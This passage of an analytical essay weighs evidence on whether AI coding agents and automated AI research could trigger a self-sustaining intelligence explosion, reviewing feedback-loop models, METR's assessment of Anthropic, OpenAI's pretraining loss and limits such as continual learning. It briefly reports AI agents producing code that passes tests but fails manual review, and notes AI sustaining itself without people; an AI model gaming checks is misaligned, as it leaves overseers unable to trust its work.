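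If extra labour can at most quintuple research output, the coding thesis probably holds only if AGI is already near or growth in chips and staff slows. A self-sustaining loop would remove this limit.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the two steps that such a loop repeats. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The loop sustains itself if

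$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The second term is how strongly research effort responds to AI's abilities, and the third is how strongly those abilities respond to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% more effort per point, compounded continuously.

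Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even if it were right, and AI had given no help at all at the start, the gain would be only

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

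per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

This counts against the idea that the loop was already self-sustaining by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about what comes next, because an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation a "very loose" first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

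An acceleration could also stop partway. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some of the methods that go into a model. For example, if two processes each account for half of a model's computing cost and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed.

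Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength is based on Cunningham and colleagues' model. With their values for the other two terms, his conclusion would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. That is much lower than Anthropic's staff estimated, but it isn't absurd, because an engineer who writes code four times faster doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research.

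According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that further acceleration will take exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The last point has not held up well, since METR later attributed most of an acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Smith adds that outsiders can't check the data behind this finding.

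Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, even as progress accelerated. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Supporters of the loop can accept this, because in the model above progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

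Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks models will improve quickly at AI research, as they did at mathematics once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. AI research has similar measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is in turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game, and in building the data and practice tasks behind it.

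Patel answered partly with an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects AI systems to take it over. This is a good reply to the claim that a shortage of data must stop the loop, at least for pretraining. It doesn't answer the objection about chips, because finding out which filter works best still requires training models.

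The time each loop takes can also limit growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If each new generation of models took at least three months to build, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however good each one was at research. Growth could still be faster than exponential under that limit.

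### A forecast that relies mostly on chips

Kwa's simpler model combines several of these pieces. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Software efficiency $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing by $1-f$ applies Amdahl's law, because people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher $\beta$ makes improvements harder to find. As software and computing power improve, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

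In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. In most simulations, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Kwa calls some of the assumptions deliberately conservative, since AI never automates research completely and the model includes no separate gain from superhuman research taste. The assumption that labour and compute combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function is less conservative, because it means a shortage of chips can never stop progress.

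Most of the enormous growth in research output comes from growth in computing power, which Kwa notes adds more than growth in labour does. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, human labour goes 100 times as far. But Kwa's ranges put $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. Computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

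In the model, AI could automate nearly all AI research by 2032, with most of the progress coming from building data centres. Data centres also support general gains, so the model supports the coding thesis less than that date suggests.

Kwa's results depend most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better models automate more tasks. The second is very uncertain, because software would have to become somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times more efficient to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. Labour's share makes little difference to the date, because labour and compute both grow quickly.

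### The least certain number

Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of better AI on the rate of software progress the most uncertain link in the loop. That effect depends partly on which research tasks AI can do and partly on the elasticity of substitution. For the coding thesis, the elasticity probably matters more, because an automated coder would make one kind of labour extremely plentiful without adding chips.

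Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity is the slope of the relationship:

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{employees}}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

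One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which would mean that companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then changed one assumption. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so progress might depend on how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company can afford. Under this assumption, the same 27 observations gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would add nothing without more of these large experiments.

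The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimated elasticity would be the same if the true ratio were different but constant. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

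AI companies could measure the elasticity better by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, as well as cheaper versions in which companies use AI agents as the extra labour or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling the labour would reveal very little about how easily labour can substitute for compute. With equal weights on the two, it multiplies output by 1.38 at an elasticity of 0.7 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the labour, the figures are 2.4 and 4.3. Few companies could hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but they could give some teams ten times as many coding agents and no extra chips for experiments.

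## What has been measured inside AI companies

Without trials of that kind, outsiders have to judge AI's effect on research from a company's own records. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up research substantially before anyone had built an automated coder.

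### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but they saw those models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them.

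The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

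Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

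Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

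The private evidence suggested a larger speedup than Anthropic had disclosed. In a public document in August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

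### A single jump or a lasting acceleration

Taken alone, the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, followed by progress at the old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers two possible reasons for the jump. Mythos may be larger than its predecessors, or Anthropic may have tuned it to the company's internal benchmarks.

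A single jump is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, given the results from the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if progress then continues at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Progress probably sped up for longer than one release, but part of the 1.9 may reflect a single large model.

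The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speedup, which is that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise credits reasoning models with an acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

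This would help explain why the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers, since OpenAI's earlier speedup had already made the combined trend steeper. But METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the speedup to AI. If Anthropic was only late to adopt reasoning training, its progress should stay at the new pace, as OpenAI's did. But if AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, progress should keep speeding up, unless improvements become harder to find just as quickly.

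### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues for this in three steps, all of which assume that METR's estimate of the speedup is about right and that AI caused most of it.

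Cotra first separates better methods from larger training runs. She measures a model's capabilities by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. Training compute was not growing faster than before, so better methods had to account for all the extra progress. If methods and training compute had each contributed half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates the multiple at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

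The second step assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's progress had been faster for several months, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speedup had reached a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about 12.

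A tenfold speedup of this kind is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because large teams spend time coordinating and repeat each other's work. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, with all their reading, thinking and talking sped up.

The third step matters a great deal. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the second step gives about 6 times the labour. Cotra's figure of ten then implies that the faster progress so far has raised the research output needed for this rate of improvement by only about a quarter. But suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do in using a return to research of 1, that methods normally become three times as efficient each year and that doubling their efficiency makes further gains twice as hard to find. After half a year at the faster pace, Anthropic's methods would be about 2.3 times as efficient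 as under the old trend. Keeping up that pace would then require 5.7 times as much research output as without AI, which would take more than 30 times the labour.

No published staff estimate is close to 30 times the labour. Either improvements are not getting harder to find that quickly, or AI's help with labour explains less of the acceleration than Cotra assumes. A smaller acceleration would also require much less labour. If Anthropic was progressing 1.4 times as fast, and methods had supplied half of past progress, the first two steps would give only about 3 times the labour.

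Cotra adds that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speedup would have to compound strongly, and METR's public figures can't show whether it does. The figures compare the average pace in two periods, so they give little information about how much each new model speeds up research.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several narrower measures. The table also includes two later figures on code, taken from its October 2026 securities filing as reported by Infobae, and the company's September estimate of how much research Claude leads.

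| Measure | Result | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Who writes the code that Anthropic adopts |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026, over 45 times in summer | The quantity of code |
| Staff survey | About 4 times the output (March 2026) | Employees' own estimates |
| Training-speed test | 52 times faster (April 2026) | Improving code towards a fixed goal |
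| Choosing the next research step | Better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time (April 2026) | Judgement at moments when the researcher took a detour |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% (May 2026) | Claude's rating of whether Claude succeeded without correction |
| Research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's models of who led the work |

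Code per engineer is the weakest guide to the speed of research. It rose from 8 times the 2024 level to more than 45 times from one quarter to the next, but METR estimated only a doubling of overall progress for the year. Anthropic says even the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But if Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, the fixes did not free up four years of a person's time for work on its models.

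On other tasks, Claude saves time directly. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days, and required diagnosis as well as coding.

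Claude has also run an AI safety research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude's agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

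The 26% figure for research led by Claude seems the most relevant to the coding thesis, but even if people spent no time on that share of the work, their research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from Claude's help with projects that people still lead. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. His estimate depends on models rating their own contribution, and a few months of rapid growth from almost nothing are a poor guide to when Claude could do the hardest remaining work.

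### Whether people can tell how much faster they are

In the March survey, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced using Mythos Preview relative to what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but considered the overall claim plausible.

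Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how much the 4x claim would require if "productive" covered everything an employee does. Anthropic would have to value its AI systems as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The post calls a speedup that large very unlikely. But an employee who finishes coding four times faster could honestly report a fourfold gain if they were thinking mainly of coding.

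METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR knew from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

That research included a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on software they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

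Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that AI now speeds developers up rather than slowing them down. But the old method could no longer measure the effect reliably, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept some of the tasks where it helped most out of the trial. The developers' misjudgement in 2025 is still a reason to be careful about relying on Anthropic's figures of 4 and 12, and about treating the 12 as confirmation of Cotra's 10.

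### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

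$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

so a lower number is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

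Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

Coding agents are only one possible cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary human research and spare computing power accumulated for two years while OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining, and that within a few months the company solved its pretraining problems and used both. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's new model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could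 come as soon as 2027, like the one AI has already brought to mathematics, so he seems to expect the biggest gains of this kind in the future.

Even if loss falls seven times as fast, abilities may not improve seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) acknowledges this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve.

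Gains made after pretraining can be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text. This makes it somewhat less worrying that OpenAI's test consists entirely of the company's own code, though OpenAI's models may behave differently.

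OpenAI's loss data show a sharp break in 2026, but two broader measures of its models' abilities do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that could explain the difference. Models may vary in how much they benefit from producing more text while working on a problem, so a better base model might gain less from long reasoning than an older one did.

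### Coding or better models

METR's assessment is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it is weaker evidence that the lead in coding will bring AGI closer, because most of the tasks had clear goals and results that a program or another model could grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work, and METR gives the same doubt as one reason its estimate could be too high.

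Other abilities have improved. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, and models have made large gains on GDPval's professional tasks. But to find out whether performance on such tasks is improving faster than before, researchers would need comparable results from well before October 2025. If the abilities that models still need for AGI are improving at the same pace as before, faster progress on well-specified tasks does little to make AGI arrive sooner.

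The cause of the speedup is just as hard to identify. Anthropic's index covers many subjects, so a rise in it is a general gain, whether it comes from reasoning training, a larger model or research that AI made faster. Pachocki sees most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that models get from predicting large amounts of data. If he is right, better prediction would improve coding and other skills together, and the improved coding would help researchers find better ways to train the next model.

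Coding seems to provide much of AI's help with research. One Anthropic employee says that people come up with the ideas, and models then implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Most of that work is writing and running code, so a model with good general knowledge but poor coding skills would have difficulty doing it. METR's 80%, however, is an estimate for all of AI's help. To isolate the part that depends on coding, a company could let some teams use AI for everything except writing and running code, and compare their progress with that of other teams.

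The coding thesis holds only if the lead in coding at least doubles the average pace of progress until AGI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and work that would have taken ten years takes six. If the pace is actually 1.4 times the old one and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and the same work takes nearly eight years. An automated coder should help more than the systems of 2026, so doubling the pace is achievable on well-specified tasks. That would halve the time to AGI only if the same speedup applied to learning a job, running a long project and the other things AI systems still do badly.

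## Whether automated AI research could supply the missing abilities

AI systems still struggle to learn a job or run a long project, so the coding thesis depends on faster AI research producing those abilities too. Mowshowitz expects it would, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher could use it to build better AI and would quickly get a system that does all digital work. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) is more doubtful. Lambert thinks models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

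Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capabilities separately, which allows for both outcomes. AI systems could keep improving at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most paid work, in which case research could accelerate for years without producing AGI.

Patel argues that progress in narrow areas also improves performance on other tasks. He calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between those two models. But that earlier progress came from far more chips and a great deal of data from human experts, as well as better research. A thought experiment can isolate research's contribution.

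### A sealed data centre

Suppose an AI company has AI researchers that are better than any person at AI research. It runs 100,000 copies of them in a data centre, gives them everything it has stored, including its copy of the public web, and cuts the connection to the outside. They get no more chips, no new data and no people to ask, but they can write software, run experiments and train new models. After a year, the company reconnects the data centre and compares their best model with skilled people. (The fixed stock of chips might slow the research a great deal, but here the concern is what it could achieve at any speed.)

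Learning on the job is one ability the model would need. Continual Learning Bench, a test described by the data company Snorkel AI, runs each system twice, once with what it has retained from earlier tasks and once without. The difference in scores measures how much the system learned, whereas a single score would mostly reflect its starting ability. At launch, the best systems had a normalised gain of only about 25%. Keeping the earlier work in the model's context (the text it can process at once) worked better than more elaborate memory software, one example of which cost eight times as much for a third of the gain.

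Many agents pass written notes from one session to the next. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares this to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once and leaves notes for the next, and nobody learns to play.

The AI researchers could work on this problem without outside data. They could program thousands of simulated offices, each with its own suppliers and unwritten rules, and reward a model for doing better in its sixth month than in its first. But the simulated suppliers would be limited by what their designers could imagine. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is much more complex than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection would be decisive if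 the model had to learn the facts of real offices from simulations, but it is weaker here because the model only has to learn how to get to know a new office.

A closely related ability is learning from few examples, which Chollet made central to intelligence. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much text as a person does, and one trained on 200 trillion gets about a million times as much.

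Larger models need less data, but size can't close a gap this wide. A standard formula for a model's error in predicting text is

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. When a developer balances $N$ and $D$ to get the most from a given amount of computing power, the parameter term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. With $\beta$ at about 0.28, the model could manage with less text by a factor of

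$$1.8^{1/0.28} \approx 8$$

Patel puts the factor at about 10. Either way, the model would still need at least 10,000 times as much text as a person.

Some people dispute the comparison because a child also sees and touches things, and because evolution prepared the brain. Patel replies that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model. In the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, one participant estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent as everyone else. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but these replies suggest most of it is real.

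Automated AI researchers would have good ways to measure progress on learning from limited data. Patel suggests training a model only on text from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it can work out general relativity. A test like this requires no new data, because the researchers can hide some of what they already have. They could also build on EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It learns more from each real move by playing dozens of imagined games.

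Judgement on open-ended work is harder to measure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Those researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they kept following approaches that had obviously failed. *Monday AI Radar 23* uses Henry Stanley's distinction between craft taste, which AI has largely mastered, and editorial taste, the judgement of what is worth making.

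The AI researchers in the data centre are assumed to have excellent judgement about AI research, but they may have little about which product a company should drop. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* predicts that automated research would by default concentrate on what it can measure. For judgement they can't measure, the researchers would have to rely on records of people's preferences. The web has millions of book reviews and court rulings, but few honest accounts of why a company cancelled a product.

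Automated AI researchers would not have access to undocumented knowledge. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recounts a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel objected that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that employers value people because they don't need a new training procedure for every small part of a job.

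Researchers in the data centre could not discover how that laboratory prepares its slides, but a newly hired biologist doesn't know either and learns from a few corrections. A model that learned equally fast could match skilled people without having the knowledge in advance. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who points out that experienced, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and expects AGI to do the same. Undocumented knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly because current models learn slowly.

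Most definitions of AGI don't require physical skill, but a great deal of human work does. People can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, so existing hardware could already do much useful work with a better learner in control. As of mid-2026, millions of hours of recorded demonstrations had not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

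The isolated researchers could train robot controllers in simulated physics, but they couldn't test the controllers on real cloth or a drawer that sticks. Import AI (2026) describes humanoid robots as the main condition for AI that can sustain itself without people. Automated researchers might design a controller that learns quickly, but someone would still have to give it a robot body and let it practise.

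### Whether a new learning method needs a breakthrough

Automated AI research has its best chance of producing AGI if it finds a much better learning method. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models lack something fundamental. In a November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks progress now depends on new ideas. Byrnes also expects AGI to require a different kind of learning algorithm. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

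If they are right, there is a third path to AGI, in which the decisive step is discovering a new learning principle. Human researchers could discover it with little help from coding agents, and then neither thesis would describe what mattered most. But if coding agents sped up the discovery, that would support the coding thesis.

In 2025, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers would make such a discovery, because they would lack a child's basic learning abilities yet have to solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. By November 2026, he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and experts in every field by 2030.

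Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks this kind of problem-solving is worth even more in AI research, where a training recipe that works is valuable even if nobody understands why. He also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

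Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, is less sure that this is enough. He discussed the matter with John Schulman and Beren Millidge in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill contrasted research towards a measurable goal with research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example was Alec Radford's decision to train models to predict text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. A system that excelled at improving game scores might never have made that change. O'Neill worried that AI progress could stall because it needed a new approach that current AI could not invent.

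Researchers looking for a better learner have a clearer goal than Radford had. They want a model that learns a new game or job from as little experience as a person needs, and they can measure whether it does. They lack the method, so the problem is closer to proving a hard theorem than O'Neill's example suggests. But checking a method is much more expensive than checking a proof, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Patel's analogy with mathematics is therefore a good reason to take automated discovery seriously, though not a reliable way to estimate how fast it would be.

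Lambert argued in an Interconnects essay that larger and better systems would eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning on the job, without a new algorithm. If so, general gains would supply the missing ability, and AI research would affect how soon developers could afford such systems.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the strongest case that a method found inside a data centre would work outside it. The learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero masters both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer began as a way to process language and now handles images, sound and robot control. An AI company could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then check that it also works on a complicated online game, accounting software and a badly designed government computer system.

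This is a much better argument for the coding route than the hope that coding skill itself will transfer. But learning methods don't always transfer either. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, works far better on code than on work that no program can check. AlphaZero and the transformer are also successes that people remember, and they don't show how many other methods failed outside their original fields.

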